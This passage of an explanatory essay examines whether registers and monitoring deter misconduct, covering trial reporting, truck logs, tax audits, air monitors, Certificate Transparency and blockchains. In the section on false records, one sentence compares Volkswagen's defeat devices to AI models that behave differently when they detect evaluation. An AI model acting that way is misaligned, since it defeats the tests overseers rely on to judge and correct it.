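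The FDA has done somewhat more since then. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal ones since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026). DeVito and colleagues had counted 2,487 trials with late or missing results by September 2019. Even if each preliminary notice had concerned a different one of those trials, the notices would have covered fewer than one in ten.

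After a campaign group petitioned the FDA, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to start imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In October 2026, it sent noncompliance letters to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

In March 2026 the agency also sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers. The FDA's internal analysis (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely overdue, compared with 36% in the 2019 study. But the two analyses may have counted different trials, and sponsors of older trials have had longer to post results, so the figure could improve even if sponsors were no more punctual. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that results took more than a year to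 appear, on average, for studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024.

European law also provides for fines, but reporting is incomplete there too. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) gives figures for French trials that ended in 2021. Within three years, sponsors had made results available for 69% of private-sector trials but only 21% of public-sector ones.

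### Concealment or poor administration?

Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in the field, blame most failures on missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible.

The 2019 data partly support the lawyers. Companies have the most to gain from hiding a failed drug, yet they were more likely than universities to report on time. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31% reported on time. Sponsors with many trials, which can afford staff to handle the paperwork, did far better than those with few. But once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored it. This would make sense if companies seldom miss a deadline by accident, so that a larger share of their missing results is withheld on purpose.

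If most lapses are administrative, reminders may achieve more than fines, as a single email did at the hospital where employees were snooping. The FDA could have tested this by first sending its March messages to a randomly chosen half of the sponsors.

A legal duty seems to have some effect even when nobody enforces it. DeVito and colleagues saw a surge of postings as each trial's deadline approached. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had posted summary results for 46% of trials at seven universities, compared with 77% in an earlier study of trials subject to US reporting mandates. Almost none of the trials at thirty British universities were subject to the US law, and *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that about 90% of the completed ones had no results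 on ClinicalTrials.gov.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of the law, because the trials it covers are more often backed by a large company. The universities may also have published some of the missing results in journals.

### Did registration change what researchers published?

A researcher who measures twenty outcomes and reports only the one that improved can make a useless drug look effective. Registration should expose this, because anyone can compare the article with the registered plan. In 2009 Mathieu and colleagues did so for 323 published trials. Fewer than half had an adequate registration, and in 31% of those that did, the main outcome in the article differed from the registered one. The change favoured a statistically significant result in 19 of the 23 cases where the researchers could assess its effect.

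Goldacre and colleagues later tested what happens when outsiders complain. They checked 67 new trials in five leading medical journals against the original plans and found that 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting. They sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Some of these journals had helped to make registration compulsory in 2005. Their editors could easily require a registration number, but comparing the reported outcomes with the registered ones takes time and can embarrass both the journal and the researchers.

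Some evidence suggests that published results became more honest anyway. In 2015 Kaplan and Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their plans in advance. Registration would explain the drop if researchers had previously been picking their outcomes after seeing the data. But standard treatment had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better.

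*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the 2007 law. Before the law, 29 trials failed to show a clear benefit. Companies left 10 of these unpublished, and 7 appeared in journals with a misleading interpretation. After the law, only 6 trials failed to show a clear benefit, and all were published, one with a misleading interpretation.

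The difference is in the right direction, but six trials are too few to rule out chance. All of these trials supported drugs that won approval. Sponsors had posted results for all the later trials, usually within 30 days of approval, so they were far more diligent than sponsors in general. Abandoned drugs are a harder test, because no doctors are waiting to prescribe them and asking for the data.

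### Registers of company owners

People can use a company to hide who receives a bribe or who is behind a winning bid. Since 2016 British companies have had to name the people who control them, typically anyone with more than a quarter of the shares, in a free public register. For years Companies House, the agency that runs the register, accepted entries without checking them. *The Companies We Keep*, a 2018 analysis of the data by the campaign group Global Witness, found that more than 4,000 of the listed owners were under two years old.

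The group could spot these entries only because the register was public. But outsiders who find an impossible owner still don't know who the real owner is, and they can't force the company to tell them.

In November 2025 Britain began requiring new directors and owners to prove their identity, and gave existing ones a year to do the same. The checks should keep out young children and invented people, but they can't establish whether an adult with a valid passport controls the company or is standing in for someone else. To find that out, an investigator would need other evidence, such as bank records that show where the profits go.

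The United States chose a confidential register. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, for use by law enforcement and, in some cases, banks. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, more than 99% of those originally covered. Owners can now stay out of the register by forming their companies in Delaware instead of abroad.

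U4 searched for studies from 2021 to 2025 on whether ownership registers reduce corruption and found none. The case for the registers is that they help investigators, who can use even a false entry as evidence that someone lied.

### When a register is more than a list

A register can deter misconduct when the entry itself shows a breach and the people who look for breaches can harm those responsible. European contract notices partly meet these conditions, because a journalist can easily see that an official skipped open bidding and can write about it. The trial register makes late results just as visible, but most sponsors have had little to fear from being named. A drug company, for example, sells to doctors who rarely know which of its trials are overdue.

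A gatekeeper can enforce registration without publicity by refusing to deal with anyone who has not registered. Medical journals did this without fining anybody. But a gatekeeper enforces only what it checks, and the journals checked that a plan existed, not whether researchers had followed it. If Congress gave it the power, the FDA could apply the same method to results, for instance by refusing to consider a sponsor's next application until the sponsor has put its overdue results online.

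A register without a gatekeeper or a credible sanction is mainly a list, but it can still be useful to honest people. For example, a doctor reviewing the evidence on a drug can see on ClinicalTrials.gov that a trial with 600 patients ended three years ago and has posted no results. The doctor can then write to the sponsor or treat the published successes with more caution.

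## How do people and firms adapt to being recorded?

People who know what will be checked can comply on that point and break the rules elsewhere. For example, medical journals checked that each drug trial had a registration number, but some researchers registered a trial with one main outcome and then reported another. This displacement can cancel some or all of a record's benefit, or do more harm than the original misconduct.

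### When better measurement makes things worse

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provided the standard theory. It models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A teacher, for example, should raise pupils' test scores but also encourage their curiosity, which no test captures well. If the school pays for test scores, the teacher has a reason to spend less time on everything else. An employer who cares about both tasks may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage, even if one task can be measured well and workers respond strongly to incentives.

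The same logic applies to misconduct. Imagine a truck driver who has to gain 10 hours a month to keep up with a delivery schedule. The driver can gain h hours by working past the legal limit and s hours by speeding. The more the driver relies on either method, the greater the risk of getting caught, so the expected cost in fines is

½ × a × h² + ½ × b × s²

where a and b stand for how strictly someone checks working hours and speed. The driver pays least when one more hour would cost the same by either method, which means a × h = b × s. Suppose also that an hour gained by speeding does three times as much harm as an hour worked past the limit.

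| | Hours to gain | a | b | h | s | Total harm (h + 3s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper logbook | 10 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Electronic log | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Electronic log, easier schedule | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |

The electronic log cuts illegal working hours by more than a third, but the driver speeds more, so total harm rises from 14 to 20. Harm falls below its original level only if the driver also has less time to make up.

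A real driver might give up some deliveries and replace only part of the lost time. In general,

share of the gain cancelled = φ × k

where φ is the amount of new misconduct for each unit that the record prevents, and k is how harmful a unit of the new kind is compared with the old. With k = 3, a driver who makes up a third of the lost hours by speeding cancels the whole gain.

### Truck drivers who kept to their hours and drove faster

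American truck drivers used to write their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. On 18 December 2017 the US government began requiring nearly all heavy trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which draws on data from the engine. The government hoped to reduce accidents caused by tired drivers. According to the University of Arkansas's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, the Department of Transportation had forecast 1,844 fewer crashes and 26 fewer deaths a year.

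*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compares small trucking firms with eight large ones that had installed electronic logging devices years earlier. It uses four million roadside inspections and all crashes on the federal record from January 2017 to September 2018. At firms with a single truck, violations of the hours rules fell by 43%, while violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, rose by 26%. Drivers often earn more by covering more miles. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott suggests that the new rule requiring the devices had reduced drivers' productive time and they were trying to work faster.

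The evidence on crashes is less clear. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, cited the study in reporting that crashes rose by 11.6% among independent drivers who own their truck and by 9% among firms with 2 to 20 trucks. The finding in the published paper is weaker. Crashes at small firms did not fall relative to those at large firms, and may have increased. Because these are counts, they would also have risen if small firms had driven more miles in 2018. But the large safety gains that were forecast clearly did not occur over this period, even though drivers complied much better with the rule that was supposed to produce them.

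Steve Bryan, the head of the trucking data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding on speeding but not the results on crashes. He told CCJ, another trade publication, that speeding violations had fallen dramatically across the industry. Many logging systems also send a truck's speed to the company's office, and Bryan thought drivers slowed down because managers could see their speed.

Bryan compared the eight months before 1 April 2018, when strict enforcement began, with the eight months after. This test is weaker than the one Scott and colleagues used because it has no comparison group, it sets autumn and winter against spring and summer, and the mandate already applied for over three months of the earlier period. Still, both findings could be partly right. A driver at a large company has a manager who can complain about speeding, while an independent driver does not. The device may therefore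 have displaced misconduct mainly where nobody was looking at the speed data.

The government has not closed this gap. *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), from the federal trucking regulator FMCSA, announces the withdrawal of a proposal to require speed limiters on heavy vehicles, on the grounds that trucks moving slower than surrounding traffic are a hazard. The regulator also kept an exemption from electronic logging for trucks made before 2000. A firm can therefore avoid electronic logging by buying an old truck, though it would pay more for fuel and repairs.

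### Taxes, tenders and customs

Tax authorities can check some parts of a company's return much more easily than others. In Ecuador, the tax authority compared companies' reported revenue with information from other sources and notified those that seemed to have declared too little. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, found that most of these companies did not respond. Those that responded raised their reported revenue to match the authority's figure, when the notice gave one, but also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue.

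Companies pay tax on profit, which is revenue minus costs. If a company admits to another $100,000 of sales but also invents $96,000 of costs, its taxable profit rises by only $4,000. At a tax rate of 25%, the state collects an extra $1,000 instead of $25,000. In the formula, φ is 0.96 and k is 1, because a dollar of invented costs reduces tax by as much as a dollar of hidden revenue.

Some of the extra costs may have been real, since a shop that hides a sale may also hide what it paid for the goods so that the two sets of records agree. Whether or not the costs were real, the notices recovered almost no tax. Third-party records cover most of an employee's taxable income in Denmark, but in Ecuador they covered only one side of a firm's tax calculation. Carrillo and colleagues think these records could become more useful in Ecuador as they cover more kinds of transaction and the tax authority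 gets better at checking the remaining items.

Honest officials may also avoid whatever auditors examine most closely. Public bodies in Chile can buy goods through an auction or, in some circumstances, directly from a supplier they choose. The law favors auctions because they are more open. But an auction involves more steps, and an auditor can find fault with each one. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that auctions underwent more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts and led to twice as many detected infractions.

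Gerardino and colleagues found that public bodies held fewer auctions after being audited. Fewer suppliers competed for their contracts, and small, local and existing suppliers became more likely to win. The study compared bodies on either side of a cut-off for being audited, so the audited ones were probably not worse to begin with. It does not show that corruption rose. Purchasing officers saw the consequences of an infraction as severe, and choosing a supplier directly gave them fewer chances to make a mistake.

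European officials moved the opposite way, towards open bidding, when the EU made its contract notices easier to download. Officials may be avoiding whatever they expect reviewers to criticise. Journalists criticise a lack of competition, whereas the Chilean auditors mostly checked whether officials had followed the steps of their chosen procedure.

When a reform in the Philippines strengthened enforcement against one method of avoiding import duties, importers used that method less and another method more (Yang 2008, *Can Enforcement Backfire?*). The reform applied only to shipments from some countries, so Yang could compare them with shipments from elsewhere. He could not rule out that total evasion had stayed the same.

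The shift was larger for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. Yang interprets this as a sign that switching has a fixed cost. If a new way of avoiding duty costs $10,000 to set up, an importer will pay that to save $200,000 a year but not to save $2,000. Displacement may therefore be worst among the largest offenders, whose misconduct matters most.

### Unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to decide whether counties meet national limits on particle pollution. A county that fails has to impose stricter rules on its factories and can lose federal highway money. To save money, many monitoring sites sampled the air only once every six days, on dates the EPA published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days.

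Between 2001 and 2013, the air around 1,193 sites monitored on a six-day schedule contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Neither weather nor traffic follows a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the most likely cause. Sites with daily monitoring showed no gap, and the gap disappeared at sites that stopped monitoring permanently.

The gap was much larger than average, at over 7%, when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had been clean. Large gaps were more likely in counties with a lot of wood-product manufacturing, which often runs below full capacity and can easily cut output for a day. Some local governments also seem to have contributed to the gap. They were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less, on days when a monitor was running. This increase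 accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so the warnings can't explain much of the gap.

Polluters did not simply move their emissions to other days. After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have been running and barely changed on the rest. The schedule had therefore made the air slightly cleaner one day in six. The problem was that the EPA treated those days as typical. Suppose a county's monitor showed an average of 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre, when the limit was 15. If pollution was 7% higher on the other five days, the true average was

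14.5 × (1 + 5/6 × 0.07) ≈ 15.3

and the county should have failed. The example is rough, because satellites measure the whole column of air rather than the air at ground level, and few counties would have had so large a gap all year.

Daily monitoring would have closed the gap at a modest cost. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a site would cost about $41,000 a year with daily sampling and $21,000 with sampling every six days. By 2023 only 20% of fine-particle sites still ran intermittently.

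More recent figures are harder to interpret. *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, covers 2014 to 2020. When monitors were offline, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher at sites that sampled every three days and 4% higher at daily sites. The result for six-day sites was inconclusive. Zou had found no significant gap at the three-day sites.

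The watchdog's pollution estimates were less independent of the monitors than Zou's, because they combined satellite data with monitor readings. A daily monitor can also go offline for an innocent reason that coincides with bad air, such as a wildfire. The EPA's air office said its own analyses, which it did not share, did not support the findings, but it still stopped publishing the schedule.

Keeping the dates secret does little if a polluter can see the readings as they come in. In 2017 Texas gave a company data from a nearby monitor every five minutes. The company allegedly used the data to adjust its emissions so the monitor would record less pollution.

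### Bank accounts in uncovered countries

During the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies pressed tax havens to sign treaties on sharing bank information. Each treaty covered only two countries, so a treaty between France and Switzerland let French tax officials ask about French clients of Swiss banks, but not about those of banks in Singapore.

The Financial Transparency Coalition's *The End Of Banking Secrecy?* (2012) describes recordings that caught one of France's richest people and a wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager thought it too risky either to leave the money in Switzerland or to bring it home, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay.

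Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The end of bank secrecy?*, found in data on bank deposits that tax evaders moved money to havens that had no treaty with their home country and did not bring it back. The least cooperative havens gained deposits as a result. An earlier version of the paper adds that most evaders did not respond to the treaties at all, and that the minority who moved their money shifted a modest amount in total. Johannesen and Zucman therefore found little displacement, but also little improvement in tax compliance.

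Those who stayed may have thought the treaties were no threat. The French treaty provided information only on request, so French officials presumably needed a reason to ask about a particular person. In the deterrence formula, the treaty raised coverage but left the review rate low.

### False records

People can also leave their conduct unchanged and falsify the record. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully during them. The cars emitted far more on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the fraud, but researchers discovered the high emissions by measuring the exhaust while driving. Some AI models similarly behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated.

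Some shops and restaurants use software that deletes part of the day's cash sales from the till. It can also renumber the remaining receipts so none appear missing. A tax inspector who compares the till with the accounts will find that they match, because the owner controls both. To catch the owner, the inspector needs a record from outside the business, such as a supplier's record of how much flour a pizzeria bought.

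Truck logs can be falsified too. In November 2026 the US regulator removed 133 logging devices from its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once (Lockridge, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, 2026). Trucking companies caught tampering with their logs have a 56% higher crash rate (FleetOwner, *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*, 2026). Tampering may not cause the extra crashes, since a company willing to fake its logs may also neglect its brakes.

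Leaving out an inconvenient entry is safer than inventing a false one, because a gap can be blamed on broken equipment. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for American air monitors that tended to be off on days when local governments had forecast bad air. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The method shows suspicious timing but can't prove intent at any one site.

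Officials who switched off an air monitor would have run little risk of being caught. In a 2024 review of the San Francisco Bay Area's monitoring, EPA staff examined about 20 data points in detail. The EPA's watchdog estimated that the local agency would have submitted 446,004 data points for fine particles alone over the three years such a review covers.

Officials who can't alter a record may try to influence whoever keeps it. In China, local bureaus used to understate pollution figures to meet their targets, and private firms now operate the monitoring stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, examines how cities award other contracts to the firm that runs their monitors. A reform had no effect on such contracts where the official was 58 or older, which suggests that younger officials were awarding them to improve their chances of promotion.

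### How much of the gain was lost

The studies measure different things, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide.

| | Conduct that the record covered | Adaptation | Share of the gain cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trucks | Hours violations down 43% at single-truck firms | Unsafe-driving violations up 26% | Possibly all, since crashes did not fall |
| Ecuadorian companies | Reported revenue up $1 | Reported costs up 96 cents | 96% |
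| Philippine imports | Less use of the targeted method | More use of another method | Possibly all |
| Offshore deposits | Some money left havens with a treaty | Money moved to other havens | Most or all, but the shift was modest |
| US air monitors | Slightly cleaner air on monitored days | No improvement on other days | None, but the readings made the air look cleaner than it was |
| Chilean purchasing | Not measured | Fewer auctions | Unknown |

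Falsification doesn't fit into the table, because people who successfully forge a record haven't improved their behavior, so there is no improvement to cancel. The loss depends on how many people can forge the record. For example, Chinese officials hid a great deal of pollution while local bureaus still controlled the readings.

Large displacement is probably less common than these cases suggest. Researchers tend to look for it where they already suspect it, and a study that finds a record backfiring attracts more attention than one that finds nothing unusual. Many of the records described earlier produced gains that lasted even after people adapted. India's new payment system kept wage spending down for years, and the Indonesian audits reduced the total amount of missing money even though officials gave more jobs to relatives. Some adaptation is welcome, as when restaurant servers worked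 harder for tips.

The difference seems to depend largely on whether people can get the same benefit another way. An Ecuadorian company only had to enter a larger number in a different box on the form. A village official in Bihar who could no longer claim wages for invented workers would have had to steal from another fund, which had its own paperwork and required bribing other people.

Misconduct is also harder to shift elsewhere when the record covers the final outcome rather than only one contribution to it. The Indonesian engineers estimated what the whole road had cost, so an official would not have escaped detection by switching from overcharging for sand to overcharging for stone. The truck log covers hours, which are only one cause of crashes. A regulator can seldom record everything that matters, but it can check whether misconduct has moved by measuring the final outcome separately,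 as Scott and colleagues did with crashes.

Yang's results suggest that displacement is more likely when the stakes are high, because finding a new method is then worth the effort. The American counties also responded most when they were close to failing. In the truck study, the smallest firms adapted most, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the pattern. The large firms already had logging devices and served as the comparison group, so we can't tell from the study how they reacted when they first installed them.

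Adaptation can also take time. The nurses with time clocks in Rajasthan came to work more often for about six months before exemptions and broken machines began to reduce the improvement. A three-month trial would have missed the failure.

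## Can cryptography make a record trustworthy?

If a restaurant owner deletes cash sales from the till, anyone who saved a short cryptographic code beforehand can detect the deletion. But the code can't show whether staff entered a sale correctly, or at all.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. For example, the widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a code that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. According to the NIST standard for these functions, it is computationally infeasible to find data that produce a given hash, or to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. Anyone who keeps the hash of a contract can therefore check later whether a copy is identical to the original.

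A hash chain applies this to a whole log. Suppose a pizzeria's till records sales of $12, $30, $8 and $25. The till hashes the first sale, then combines each new sale with the previous hash and hashes the two together:

h₁ = H(sale 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, sale 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, sale 3)

h₄ = H(h₃, sale 4)

The last hash depends on every sale before it. If the owner deletes the $30 sale that night, the remaining sales no longer produce h₄. But the owner can calculate a new chain from the three remaining sales that looks valid. The deletion is detectable only if someone else already has h₄, for instance because the till sent it to the tax office at closing time.

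### Checking a log with a Merkle tree

An inspector must go through every entry to check a hash chain, which is impractical for a log with a billion entries. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing each entry separately, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left.

| Sale | Hash of the sale | Hash of the pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | A | AB = H(A, B) | R = H(AB, CD) |
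| $30 | B | | |
| $8 | C | CD = H(C, D) | |
| $25 | D | | |

Suppose the tax office has R, and a customer with a receipt for $8 wants to know whether the log contains that sale. The till sends the customer two hashes, D and AB, as an inclusion proof. The customer hashes the receipt to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get a root. If that root equals R, the sale is in the log. If the owner had changed the sale to $3 before the till calculated R, no hashes the owner could send would lead from the $8 receipt to R. A proof for a log with a billion entries needs only about 30 hashes, because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below.

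A consistency proof shows that entries have only been added to a log. After two sales, the tax office saved the root, AB. After four sales, the till sends the new root, R, along with CD. The office combines AB with CD and checks that the result is R. If the owner deleted the $30 sale after AB was saved, the new root is no longer built from AB, so nothing the till sends in place of CD will combine with AB to produce it.

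### An unaltered record can still be false

Cryptography can show that a record hasn't been altered, but not that it is complete or accurate. If an owner pockets a customer's cash without ringing up the sale, the log of all the other sales is still consistent. A Merkle tree preserves false entries just as it preserves true ones. Ration customers in Jharkhand signed for more grain than they received, and hashing those receipts would only have protected the wrong figures. A cryptographic proof also doesn't show that anyone has read the entries. The tamper-evident audit trails that researchers propose for language models have the same limits.

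The keeper of a log can also show different versions to different people. The pizzeria's till could send one root to the tax office and another to customers, with valid proofs for each. The tax office and customers would discover this only by comparing roots. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the original design for public logs of website certificates, states that this could be "efficiently detected", so nobody would need to trust the logs blindly. But the later specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), treats each log as a trusted third party, because methods for users to compare what they have seen were still under development.

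### The break-in that led to public logs

When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate to prove its identity. The browser accepts it if a certificate authority on its trusted list has signed it. Any authority on the list can vouch for any website, so one careless authority can put everyone at risk.

In June 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), an investigation by the security firm Fox-IT, identified 531 certificates that the intruder had issued. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the damage, but it had missed one for Google. Someone used that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran, until the certificate's contents appeared online on 28 August.

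DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder had taken over, and the investigators found signs of tampering. The absence of a suspicious entry therefore proved nothing, and nobody could say how many other false certificates existed. All certificates from the affected servers became suspect, and DigiNotar went bankrupt that September. A hash chain with its latest hash stored elsewhere would have exposed the tampering, but restoring the missing entries would have required a full copy held by someone else.

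Certificate Transparency makes such copies possible. Authorities submit each certificate to public logs run by several organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the certificate within a fixed time. Browsers that enforce the system reject certificates without enough timestamps. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they did not order, and anyone can download the entries. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes a 51-terabyte database where the monitoring company SSLMate keeps the contents of every log.

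Browsers introduced the logging requirement gradually. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome began in January 2015 with "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. Unlogged certificates of this type still worked but lost their special status. Chrome now blocks sites with unlogged certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Firefox began enforcing the requirement on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*).

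The browsers' rule brings coverage in the deterrence formula close to 1 for certificates that work in those browsers. An attacker can keep a false certificate out of the logs, but then Chrome will reject it. Medical journals made researchers register drug trials in much the same way.

This openness has drawbacks. The logs reveal website names that owners might prefer to keep private. Google rejected proposals to hide these names, because attackers and untrustworthy authorities could hide certificates in the same way. Attackers can also search the logs for authorities that often make mistakes, as the security blog Unmitigated Risk (2025) points out.

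### How Symantec lost the browsers' trust

In September 2015, the logs revealed a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. It came from Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec. According to SecurityWeek, it was an extended validation certificate, the kind that Chrome had required authorities to log since January. Symantec said its staff had created it for internal testing.

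Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the website owners' knowledge. Google found several more questionable certificates using "only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes ..." (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Outsiders could use a public log to check Symantec's account of its own misconduct, whereas nobody had been able to check DigiNotar's. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found that Symantec had been issuing such test certificates since 2009, almost six years before Chrome's first logging rule. The practice came to light less than nine months after that rule.

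Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, almost two years before it required this of everyone else. Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates* reports that a public posting in January 2017 drew attention to more questionable Symantec certificates. That summer Google and others in the industry agreed to phase out trust in Symantec's existing system, under a plan set out in Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* records that Chrome 65 stopped accepting certificates this system had issued after 1 December 2017. eWeek's *Google Sets Deadline to Replace Symantec Website Certificates* reported that Chrome 70, due in autumn 2018, would reject all certificates from the old system.

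The test certificates were only one item on Mozilla's list of problems with Symantec, so the logs were not the only reason for the company's downfall. But Symantec could not quietly withdraw the evidence they supplied, and Google could act on it, because a certificate authority has little to sell if its certificates don't work in Chrome. Symantec itself concluded that logging can be effective when website owners also monitor the logs.

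This is good evidence that public logs help people detect misconduct. It is much weaker evidence that the logs deter it, because there was no comparable count of false certificates before 2015. As Unmitigated Risk notes, nobody knows how many attackers gave up because the logs would have exposed them.

### Twelve certificates that nobody checked

The internet company Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up where websites are. If someone had a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could intercept a device's traffic, they could pose as the service and send the user to fake sites. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a small Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for this address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina put all 12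 in the public logs.

Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that staff had entered the wrong address. It revoked five within about half an hour, but the other seven remained valid for between nine days and more than three months. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it could not be certain because it could not verify Fina's statement that the secret keys needed to use them had been destroyed.

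Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice, because it operates public logs and offers its customers a free service that warns them about unexpected certificates. But its warning system did not cover numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare had also left alerts off for some of its ordinary domain names, because it had so many legitimate certificates that its staff could not keep up with the alerts.

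Outsiders discussed the certificates on the website Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two reports through its channel for security flaws and misclassified both. It began to investigate only after a third report, this one on a public mailing list. Microsoft blocked the certificates the same evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. The response took less than a day after the public report, but the first certificate had been in the logs for more than 18 months.

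The browsers' logging rule had not protected users either, because Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software already did not trust Fina. Microsoft did, and most programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not check whether a certificate is in a log. Fina could have left its certificates out of the logs and they would still have worked in programs that trusted it, which is why Cloudflare called the detection lucky.

Auditors had also missed the problem. Unmitigated Risk writes that audits of another authority are supposed to cover about 3% of its certificates, and that authorities choose the sample themselves. If Fina's auditors had checked a random 3%, they would have had about a 31% chance (1 − 0.97¹²) of seeing at least one of the 12 certificates.

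Cloudflare promised to extend its alerts to IP addresses, sort incoming reports better and work on making programs other than browsers require logging. Yang and Nakarikanti describe in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* how it later dealt with the flood of alerts. The service covers more than 650,000 customer domains, and a certificate can renew about six times a year. If each domain had one certificate renewing that often, the service would send nearly four million alerts a year, almost all about harmless renewals. One customer who had switched the alerts off said they had stopped reading them by the end.

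The service now ignores certificates that Cloudflare ordered. Cloudflare creates a new key for each certificate it orders and stores a hash of the public part. If the key of a logged certificate matches a stored hash, Cloudflare sends no alert. Without this filter the problem would have become worse, because the industry is cutting the maximum life of a certificate to 47 days by 2029, which means more frequent renewals. But the filter assumes that every order placed through Cloudflare's system is legitimate. An intruder who got into that system, as one got into DigiNotar's, could presumably order certificates without triggering an alert.

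Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring* explains that website owners still have to opt in to monitoring. Publishing a log allows anyone to review it, but each owner decides whether to do so, and the review rate for a particular website can be close to 100% or zero.

### Blockchains

A blockchain is a hash chain that many computers store and extend according to shared rules. No single keeper controls it, so rewriting old entries or showing different versions to different people is much harder. Companies and governments have therefore promoted blockchains to prevent fraud in land registers, supply chains and public procurement.

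Blockchain record-keeping projects seldom measure fraud. Georgia's land registry began storing hashes of property titles on the Bitcoin blockchain around 2017, and its supporters usually cite the number of titles recorded. Walmart and IBM showed that a blockchain system could trace a packet of mangoes to its farm in about two seconds instead of nearly a week. That would be useful during a food-poisoning outbreak, but it doesn't show that suppliers lied less about where the fruit came from. In Colombia, the World Economic Forum and its partners developed a prototype for awarding school-meal contracts. The prototype could show that the software worked, but not that officials took fewer bribes.

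*Are emerging technologies helping win the fight against corruption?* warns that cryptocurrencies, which run on blockchains, can create new opportunities for corruption. A convincing test of blockchain records would introduce them in randomly chosen land offices and compare how many owners lost property to forged deeds in those offices and in the others.

Even a successful test would probably show a benefit against only some kinds of fraud. A blockchain can expose the change if a clerk secretly alters an old title for a bribe. But if the clerk accepts a forged deed as genuine, the blockchain will preserve the false title, and the rightful owner may find it harder to get the record corrected. A supplier can also attach a valid digital label to a crate of counterfeit medicine, and bidders can agree on their prices by phone before they submit them. Someone still has to inspect the deed, open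 the crate or investigate the bidders to detect these frauds.

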